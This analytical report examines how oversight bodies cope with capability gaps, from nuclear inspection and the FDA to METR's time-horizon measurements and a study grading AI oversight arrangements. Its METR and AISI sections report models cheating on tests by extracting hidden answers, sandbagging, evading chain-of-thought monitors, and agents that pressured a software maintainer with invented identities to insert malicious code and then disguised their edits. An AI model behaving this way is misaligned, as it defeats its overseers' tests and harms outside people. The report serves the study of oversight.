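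Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA already had the formal power to request special inspections but had never used it to look for undeclared sites. An oversight body may therefore need evidence or political support before it can use its access rights.

In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Governments that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, in some cases two hours, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. This sampling also improved the inspectors' technical ability, and samples later revealed undeclared uranium at several places in Iran.

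More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it binds only those that agree to it. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. AI testers who rely on voluntary agreements could lose access in the same way. Even with full access to a model, they may be unable to recognise what is dangerous in it, a problem the inspectors in Iraq did not have.

### A capable office that lost its majority

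The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had the expertise that MMS lacked. Congress set it up in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. By the 1990s it had about 200 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million. It produced some 750 reports in all. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised its work so that neither could control it.

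In 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress on a promise to cut government, and they started with Congress's own budget. Some Republicans already distrusted Congress's Office of Technology Assessment because its reports in the 1980s had questioned whether President Reagan's missile defence programme would work. Other critics thought its studies took too long and that existing agencies could do the same job. The office closed in September 1995.

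The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was partly protected from political pressure by its statute and politically balanced board, but it depended on Congress for new funding every year. Its expertise did not protect it, and may have made it enemies by enabling it to contradict a president. If Congress really closed it because its reports were slow, better working methods might have saved it.

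The OTA advised Congress, which could do without it more easily than airlines could do without someone to certify aircraft. GAO began producing a few technology assessments in 2002 but did not set up a large dedicated team until 2019.

### Why disasters give a skewed sample

Governments appoint commissions of inquiry after disasters such as oil well blowouts, so regulators that cope with a wide capability gap leave fewer reports than those that fail. This makes it easy to mistake a wide gap for a cause of failure, even if it is just as common among regulators that succeed.

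Suppose that 80 of 100 regulators know far less than the companies they oversee, and that 10% of those 80 fail badly, as do 10% of the other 20. Eight of the ten resulting inquiries will describe a wide capability gap, so someone who reads only the inquiries may wrongly conclude that the gap caused the failures. The same problem arises when inquiries find conflicts of interest. To know how dangerous it is for an agency to both promote an industry and regulate its safety, a researcher would also need to count the agencies that did both and had no disaster.

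One disaster can also produce more than one report. Asia Pacific Initiative lists several inquiries into Fukushima, including one by the government and one by parliament. Agreement between them makes their account of Fukushima more reliable, but it provides no further evidence about how other regulators fail.

Inquiries may also find some causes more easily than others. Investigators know the outcome, so a warning that was one of hundreds at the time can look obvious. Governments also want recommendations, and a legislature can move an agency to another department much faster than the agency's inspectors can gain ten years' experience. This could lead investigators to pay too much attention to structure.

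Investigators can lack information too. The Deepwater Horizon commission had no power to compel testimony, and it published its report while engineers were still analysing the blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well.

Downer's work covers the decades in which the FAA let manufacturers' engineers certify their companies' aircraft and crashes became rare. A sample of disasters leaves out this record, so someone who read only about the 737 MAX might conclude that such delegation is reckless. The conditions under which the FAA delegates therefore seem to matter more than whether it delegates at all.

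### Nine industries compared

Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing industries without regard to whether a regulator has failed in them. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine auditing arrangements chosen this way, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, the risk of financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

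For each arrangement, they recorded who develops the audit methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The auditor might be a public body, an outsider the public body appoints, a firm the company chooses, or the company's own staff. They also rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors, using rough public measures.

| Factor | Measure |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of international technical standards, and the share still under development |
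| Possible harm to outsiders | Ratings in Britain's National Risk Register |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results |
| Market concentration | An index of how far a few firms dominate the market |
| Cost of checking a company's claims | How invasive the tests are |
| Sensitivity of the information | Official secrecy classifications |
| Rarity of the skills | Salaries |

On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43. Company accounts and radio devices had the lowest, 1.43. Advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, according to a longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024).

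Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where risks were uncertain or severe, claims were expensive to check and information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Public bodies are more independent, which matters most when a bad audit could lead to deaths, but they are slower to expand. Private auditors are more flexible, so they suit industries with many firms, well-understood risks and standard tests. For example, a public body could not easily test every new radio device, but it can supervise the private laboratories that do.

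From this they derive three questions for anyone designing an audit. Is the audit critical enough to need an independent auditor? Who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently? Which type of auditor best fits those answers?

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information and require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers.

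They also estimated how many staff the public body would need. The FAA had about 1,800 people on comparable work, or 29 for every billion dollars of industry revenue. At that ratio, the body would need about 720 for an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for 2024. Using medical devices as the model gives 100 to 200, and nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000, so the estimate depends heavily on which industry AI most resembles. It also rises in proportion to AI companies' revenue, even if they release no more models. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is an imperfect guide to how much auditing is needed.

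Some of the measures are questionable. For example, aviation's market concentration score uses figures for air transport, but the FAA was certifying the products of aircraft makers, a much more concentrated industry.

A more serious limitation is that Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the arrangements worked. They assumed that an arrangement is effective when its auditors suit the industry's conditions, and they claim no causal link. Aviation is one of two industries they single out as having heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Such a comparison can make a regulator look closely involved even when its officials do not know how powerful a crucial piece of software has become.

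The study also describes how public bodies in aviation, medicine and several other fields kept their access to information, learned from it and wrote more standardised guidelines, which later allowed private auditors to take over some of the work. The 737 MAX case suggests that what regulators have learned can go out of date when a manufacturer adds something new to a familiar product. If an AI institute handed its tests to private auditors after mastering one generation of models, it would still need its own staff, with their own access, to notice when those tests no longer suited the next generation.

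## Measurements of the gap between AI systems and those who test them

How long a test stays useful depends on how fast models improve. The best-known attempt to measure that speed comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that examines leading companies' models. Its results also show the point at which a skilled outside group can no longer tell how capable a model is.

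### Measuring models by the length of their tasks

METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays human experts to attempt most of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

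To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. A simple version is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a two-hour one, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

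A time horizon is an average over very uneven abilities. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR times people who are new to the problem, and someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

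Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a model solved every task, the data would fit any horizon well beyond the longest task. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

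The human timings are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in these timings might reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

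### Three horizons for one model

Longer tasks do not help if the model cheats on them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

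The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

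METR still had to say whether the model was dangerous. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A gap in understanding can therefore make an independent tester rely partly on the developer. METR warned against treating the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on confidential information. METR said OpenAI did not use that right to change any conclusion.

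### What a failed task shows

A tester who sees a model break into a simulated network knows it can do so. If the model fails, the tester learns much less, because the model may have lacked a tool, run out of time, followed a faulty instruction or held back on purpose. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

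Let p be the tester's estimate, before the test, of the chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Let q be the chance that a model with that capability reveals it in the test, and assume that the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50%. A clean result lowers the chance to 9% if q is 90%, to 33% if q is 50%, and to only 47% if q is 10%, in which case the test is almost useless. A success is equally convincing whatever q is.

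Since 2024, testers have had more reason to worry that q is low. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

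Those monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If a model writes that it plans to fail a test, a monitor can catch the plan. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controlled this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack reported that the model's documentation calls the loss of monitorability a "substantial decrease". GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, was better still at evading such monitors in some tests, according to passages thezvi quotes.

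These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it normally does. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning in a secret code inside ordinary text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably does what its developers intend. It may well be, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags because the monitors miss more.

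METR raised a similar worry about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's clumsy cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it and shared its findings. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would have to ask whether they had only learned to hide their misbehavior. METR says that answering that question takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers do not get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation. A legislature could require such access, but OpenAI already has it and still finds its models hard to monitor.

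### When the test itself causes harm

A tester can raise q by making the test more realistic, for example by giving the model an internet connection and turning off its safety filters. Britain's AISI did both in July 2026, in the cyber test whose agents acted against real people (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

The institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These shares are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos agent. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind.

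In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The agents had been acting for up to three days when a general security alarm detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

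Several of the causes were within AISI's control. It had not told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to leave real people alone, and it did not monitor the runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty instruction made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, but agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. This was a small case of oversight becoming obsolete, even though AISI is well funded and has skilled staff.

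AISI does not know when the agents recognized that their targets were real. If they took everything to be part of an exercise with nothing at stake, the test may overstate how badly they would behave elsewhere. But a model that recognizes a test may also behave better because it is being watched, so test recognition can skew results in either direction.

The risk extends beyond one laboratory. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that another testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day, 4 August. The tighter controls that AISI introduced after its incident may also make a model fail at something it could do on the open internet, and the tester would again have to interpret the failure.

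### Staff and computing power

METR, whose horizon figures investors and governments follow, has about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, but AI companies give it free computing credits in return for help testing their models. Measuring one model's horizon takes around 1,000 runs and at least a week or two. METR says it lacks the capacity to cover every notable release, and its list of models without a published horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

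*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. The American testing centre's whole $10 million budget would buy that much computing for fewer than 17 people, or for fewer than two at the 90th-percentile rate.

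This comparison exaggerates the gap because running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, but understates it by leaving out the far larger cost of training the models. A testing body does not need to match either expense, because checking a model costs less than building one. But the median researcher's use rose by 62% between September and October, and a public body whose budget a legislature sets once a year cannot adjust its spending that quickly.

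Free credits fill part of this gap, but they are also the kind of favour that Laffont and Tirole warn about in their model. Public funding for computing would let testers do more and end their dependence on these credits.

### What a delay of sixteen months costs

Suppose a legislature postpones a set of rules by 16 months, as the EU has done with some of its duties for high-risk AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every T months, then over a delay of D months it grows by a factor of

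2^(D/T)

If the doubling time T is four months, task length doubles four times during a 16-month delay, a 16-fold increase. If a model could do a 12-hour task when the delay began, its successor could do a 192-hour task by the end, which is nearly five working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, T. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace might have quickened since 2024. The doubling time in METR's chart before the November update was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal gives 3.6 months for the update.

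| Doubling time | Growth over 16 months | Horizon that starts at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 times | 261 hours |
| 4 months | 16 times | 192 hours |
| 7 months | 4.9 times | 59 hours |

Nobody knows whether the fast pace will last. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting things right, and it works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

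In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on real work inside two AI companies to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for the same level of reliability are more than 30 times as high. A measure that is always 30 times too high would still give the right doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

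OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Because their success rate rose even though the tasks were twice as long, the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam could still be right about work that has to succeed four times out of five. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and the mix of tasks its researchers give to agents may have changed.

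Task length is also not a direct measure of danger, and some rules become outdated faster than others. A duty to report serious accidents makes as much sense for a model that works for a week as for one that works for an hour, but a list of approved tests may be useless after task length has doubled a few times. A delay does the most harm when it postpones rules that become outdated quickly and nobody revises them in the meantime.

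METR warned in May that its tasks were too short for the best models and published longer ones in November, a little over six months later. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, they could by then have managed tasks three times as long. At that rate, a new set would stay ahead for a year only if its tasks were eight times as long as the best model could do at the start. If that model had a 40-hour horizon, the tasks would have to take 320 hours. If METR wanted 50 of them and paid two people to attempt each, they would need 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. METR could avoid most of this work by asking experts to estimate the times, as it already does for some tasks, but the measurements would then be less certain.

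### What people can still find

Testers are behind the AI systems they test, but people still do some of the relevant work better than the models. Newsroom America reported that METR, in its November update, asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing good tests is much of an oversight body's job, and overseers still understand that part better than the models do. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

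Outside testers also keep finding things that developers have missed or had reason to play down. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was one example. A more ambitious one began in August 2026, when Anthropic said it did not believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and then invited METR to check.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its best estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, which is about the threshold Anthropic had set. This does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, because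 Anthropic finished training at least one more internal model before METR's investigation ended.

Access during the investigation let METR, an outside group, learn about models the public had never seen and judge that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers have to take that figure largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

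## A comparison of six oversight arrangements on design and capability

A researcher testing whether good design can offset a capability gap would ideally compare many AI oversight arrangements that vary in both design quality and the size of the gap they face. The closest to this is Rost's April 2026 study, which grades six arrangements on six criteria. Rost did all the grading himself, and he declares as a competing interest that he runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI.

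### The arrangements and their grades

Rost chose arrangements that were operating in 2026, had enough public documents for him to judge them, and differed in level of government, type of AI, design and subject. He ordered them by the capability gap between the AI system and its human overseers.

Software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend has the narrowest capability gap. American courts use several such tools, and the best known, COMPAS, predicts reoffending little better than untrained volunteers do. The FDA's regulation of medical AI and the EU's AI Act come next. Britain's AISI and the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies have the widest gaps. The sixth case is nuclear inspection by the IAEA, which Rost included because people often propose it as a model for AI.

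He left out China because he could not read its regulations in Chinese, and AI in finance because he thought it would duplicate the FDA case. Leaving out finance is a pity, since financial regulators are experienced and have strong legal powers.

| Criterion | What Rost asks |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those in charge justify their decisions in terms that the people affected could reasonably accept? |
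| Accountability | Can an independent forum see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences? |
| Power to correct | Can somebody outside change, restrict or stop the AI system? |
| Freedom from domination | Can the people affected effectively contest decisions? |
| Subsidiarity | Does each decision rest with the most local level that can handle it? |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement have redundancy, and does it degrade gradually under stress? |

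An arrangement is "strong" on a criterion if working institutions meet the requirement, "adequate" if only minor gaps remain, "strained" if it has weaknesses it cannot fix without reform, and "failing" if nothing in place meets the core requirement.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Power to correct | Freedom from domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
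| Sentencing software | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA, medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear safeguards | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| Britain's AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
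| Voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The FDA gets its two "strong" grades because it can recall a device, demand changes or withdraw permission to sell, and has used such powers. AISI gets its "failing" grade because it has no power to make a company disclose anything, change a model or delay a release.

Voluntary commitments do worst because companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results themselves. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, outside observers considered the changes a weakening, but no outside body could demand a justification.

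### How the resilience grades came about

Sentencing software is rated "adequate" because states choose their tools separately and courts provide a further check, so no single failure could compromise sentencing nationwide. But no national body monitors these tools and no system exists for reporting their errors, so a failure might go unnoticed.

The FDA is graded "strained" because it had lost about 15% of its staff while applications were rising, and it monitors devices less closely once they are on sale than before they go on sale. It had also authorised no medical device that uses generative AI, and may lack the means to assess one. Staff numbers and the ability to assess new technology are both parts of the capability gap, so this grade reflects the gap at least as much as design.

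For the EU, Rost points to an AI Office, a board, a scientific panel, an advisory forum and at least 27 national authorities. In principle, if one failed, others could compensate, but most were not yet operating, so they could not yet do so. In early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities that the law requires. Rost acknowledges that a more sceptical grader could reasonably choose "strained".

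The IAEA changed its methods after missing secret programmes in Iraq and Libya, and it survived North Korea's departure and more than two decades of dispute with Iran. Yet Rost grades it only "adequate", the same as the EU's untested network, apparently because the agency often detects violations that nobody corrects.

AISI has no statutory basis, and ministers renamed it and narrowed its remit within 15 months of founding it. If it closed, nothing would replace it. Rost still grades it "strained" instead of "failing", partly because it publishes its testing software, Inspect, which others could go on using. The grade is generous under his own rules, which reserve "strained" for arrangements with some redundancy, and he does not list it among his borderline cases.

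Voluntary commitments are rated "failing" because no outside mechanism takes over if a company's internal safety work collapses or its key people leave, as some did at OpenAI in 2024. Competition adds to the danger because a company that spends less on safety can undercut one that spends more.

All six resilience grades depend partly on redundancy, which is itself a design feature, so some of the apparent link between good design and resilience comes from the grading.

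### Counting the strain

Rost counts how many of the six criteria are strained or failing in each arrangement, leaving out nuclear safeguards because the IAEA does not oversee AI. From the narrowest gap to the widest, the counts are:

| Arrangement | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing software | 3 |
| FDA, medical AI | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| Britain's AISI | 4 |
| Voluntary commitments | 6 |

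Oversight arrangements that face a wider capability gap tend to show more strain, but the FDA is an exception. It oversees more sophisticated AI than the courts do and shows less strain, which Rost attributes to its better design.

The pattern also depends heavily on the voluntary commitments. Rost argues for including them because in practice they are what governs the most capable AI systems. Without them, the remaining counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, and he says that four such cases would not support even a hypothesis that strain rises with the capability gap.

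Even the rise from the EU to AISI is fragile. Rost considers two of the EU's "adequate" grades, for resilience and subsidiarity, borderline. If a second grader changed one of them to "strained", the EU would tie with AISI at 4, and changing both would put the EU at 5, so the arrangement with the narrower capability gap would look worse.

### Which criteria follow the gap?

Rost's most useful claim is that the power to correct and resilience depend on institutional design, while legitimacy and freedom from domination depend on the capability gap because they require people to understand the reasons for a decision. One body can order a shutdown, and a second can take over from it, even if neither has mastered the technology. Accountability needs both understanding and power, which might explain why its grades range from "strong" to "failing".

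If he is right, governments can build more resilient oversight bodies now, without waiting for researchers to close the gap.

The grades give Rost's claim little support. Across the five AI arrangements, legitimacy and freedom from domination have identical grades: strained, adequate, strained, strained, failing. Sentencing software has the narrowest capability gap, but it gets the same grades on both criteria as AISI, which has one of the widest. Rost blames trade secrecy for much of the trouble in the courts, and a legislature could fix that by requiring disclosure. He also says his claim would be in doubt if these two criteria failed first where the gap was narrow. In sentencing they are only strained, but their grades are already lower than those for resilience and the power to correct.

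A simple check is to compare the five arrangements in all ten possible pairs and see whether the one with the wider gap has the worse grade in each pair.

| Criterion | Wider gap, worse grade | Same grade | Wider gap, better grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Freedom from domination | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Power to correct | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Resilience | 7 | 2 | 1 |

In Rost's own ratings, the first two criteria do not follow the gap much more closely than the last two, although his theory predicts that they should. Ten overlapping pairs are too few to refute his claim, but they leave it resting mostly on the theoretical argument. Rost had already sorted the criteria this way in his companion paper, so he knew what his theory predicted when he graded the six cases.

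The FDA fits the claim least well, because it has the strongest design but its resilience is graded only "strained". Rost attributes this to staff cuts, which he considers a temporary pressure and not a fault of the design. But if good design includes secure funding, the FDA's design was weaker than he suggests, and if it doesn't, resilience depends on resources as well as design.

### Where good design stops working

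Rost also argues that overseers face different kinds of obstacles as the capability gap widens. He distinguishes six forms of opacity, building on three that the researcher Jenna Burrell described in 2016.

| Form of opacity | What keeps overseers in the dark | Example | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps an understandable method secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
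| Complexity | There is more material than staff can review | The FDA's more than 1,250 authorised AI devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into technical rules, with little democratic debate | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | A way of checking that works in one field has no counterpart in another | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The AI system recognises a test and changes its behaviour | Britain's AISI | No |
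| Self-referential | The company under oversight also runs the oversight | Voluntary commitments | No |

Rost draws a line at adaptation, after the first four forms. The division is less clear than it looks, because he also says that disclosure cannot solve the epistemic form. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can count centrifuges, a tester cannot show that a model lacks an ability, even if the model never detects the test.

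Self-referential opacity fits the argument worst, because it comes from a decision about who does the checking, which is a matter of design. A restaurant that inspected its own kitchen would have the same problem, however simple its equipment. Rost says that finding this form in a low-capability case would count against his ordering. The EU's law comes close to providing such a case, because it lets most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance, including providers of fairly simple systems, although a public authority can step in.

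His list of design features is more practical. For each one, he names the point at which he expects it to stop working.

| Design feature | Where Rost found it | What it seems to help | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on future changes, agreed in advance | FDA | Power to correct | When the AI system can game the limits |
| Testing tools that anyone can use | AISI's Inspect | Accountability, resilience | When the model recognises the tools and adapts |
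| Several levels of institution | EU, IAEA | Resilience, subsidiarity | When no level can check the system better than another |
| Compulsory incident reports | FDA, California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Accountability, power to correct | When the company under scrutiny is the one reporting |
| Checks that suit the subject | IAEA | Accountability | In AI, where abilities leave nothing physical to measure |

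Rost predicted each stopping point by reasoning and did not observe any of these features before and after it reached one. Some stopping points depend on details of the design. The FDA's incident database, for example, takes reports from hospitals as well as manufacturers, so it does not rely entirely on companies reporting on themselves. An AI incident law could similarly collect reports from customers and employees.

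### The FDA's advance agreement on changes

The FDA's arrangement, which Rost considers the easiest to transfer, addresses a problem of speed. A manufacturer may want to retrain a diagnostic program several times a year, but a change that could affect safety normally needs the FDA's permission.

Since December 2022 the U.S. Code has let FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. An earlier edition of this guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), says the manufacturer should also set the pass marks in advance and test each change on data it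 did not use for training.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, went through this process. The FDA authorised the plan together with the original version of the program. The developers later retrained the program, without using any patient's data for both training and testing. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in people who did not have it. It also had to perform no worse than the original in particular groups of patients.

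The law contains some safeguards against gradual drift. The original device must be safe and effective without the planned changes. The FDA can set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify it if the device stops working as intended. Many devices reach the market because their manufacturers show that they are equivalent to an older device. Manufacturers must make that comparison with the version the FDA originally examined, not a later update, because otherwise a series of small updates could become a new standard that no official had reviewed.

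The plans could save a lot of staff time. Suppose manufacturers changed each of 1,250 devices four times a year and every change needed a review. The FDA would have to do 5,000 reviews a year. If plans covered four-fifths of the changes, it would have to do only 1,000. The change in the rules could then replace a large increase in staff, though officials would still need the expertise to judge each plan at the start.

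Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised the plans under all three of its main routes to market, but that every change must stay within the device's intended use. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said that some manufacturers "shoot for the moon" and even try to change what the device is for.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this narrowness as a limitation. The plans cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. Such changes are often impossible to foresee for innovative AI, and the plans do not suit systems that keep learning from new data. How much freedom a plan gives depends on what the regulator will accept. One of the researchers works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the point holds for anyone copying the idea.

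Rost suggests that a frontier AI company could agree in advance on capability thresholds, test methods and the conditions for outside review. Any change beyond those limits would bring in the regulator. Company safety policies are already a little like this, except that the company writes the plan, checks its own compliance and can rewrite the plan.

An outside regulator would fix that weakness but would face others. Fibresolve has one purpose, so officials can tell when a change goes beyond it. A general-purpose model has no such limit, and its developer may be unable to list its next abilities in advance. Some frontier models can also recognise a test and behave differently, which Fibresolve cannot do. The FDA's method therefore seems to be good evidence that design can make up for limited staff and slow procedures, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for not understanding the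 system.

### One gap, two designs

Rost acknowledges that design and the capability gap are confounded in every comparison between his cases, which is the main weakness of his study. Capable AI may wear oversight down, or the arrangements for the most capable AI may be weak for other reasons. Companies' commitments, for example, are voluntary because companies made them so. He offers his patterns as hypotheses for other graders to test and does not claim to have found causes.

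He also notes that the age of the institutions would explain the results about as well. He dates the FDA's start as a regulator to 1906, and it has one strained criterion. American courts were using COMPAS by 2016, and sentencing has three. The other three AI arrangements date from 2023 or 2024 and have three, four and six. Age also correctly predicts that sentencing has more strained criteria than the FDA, which the capability gap does not.

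Comparing AISI with the voluntary commitments avoids part of the problem, because both deal with frontier models. AISI has the better grade on five of the six criteria, including resilience, which suggests that design matters even when the capability gap is wide.

The exception is the power to correct, where AISI is rated "failing" and the commitments only "strained". A company can withdraw its own model, and AISI cannot make it do so. But Rost asked whether anybody *outside* the company can intervene, and the commitments give no outsider that power. He accepts that another grader might reasonably rate the commitments as failing too.

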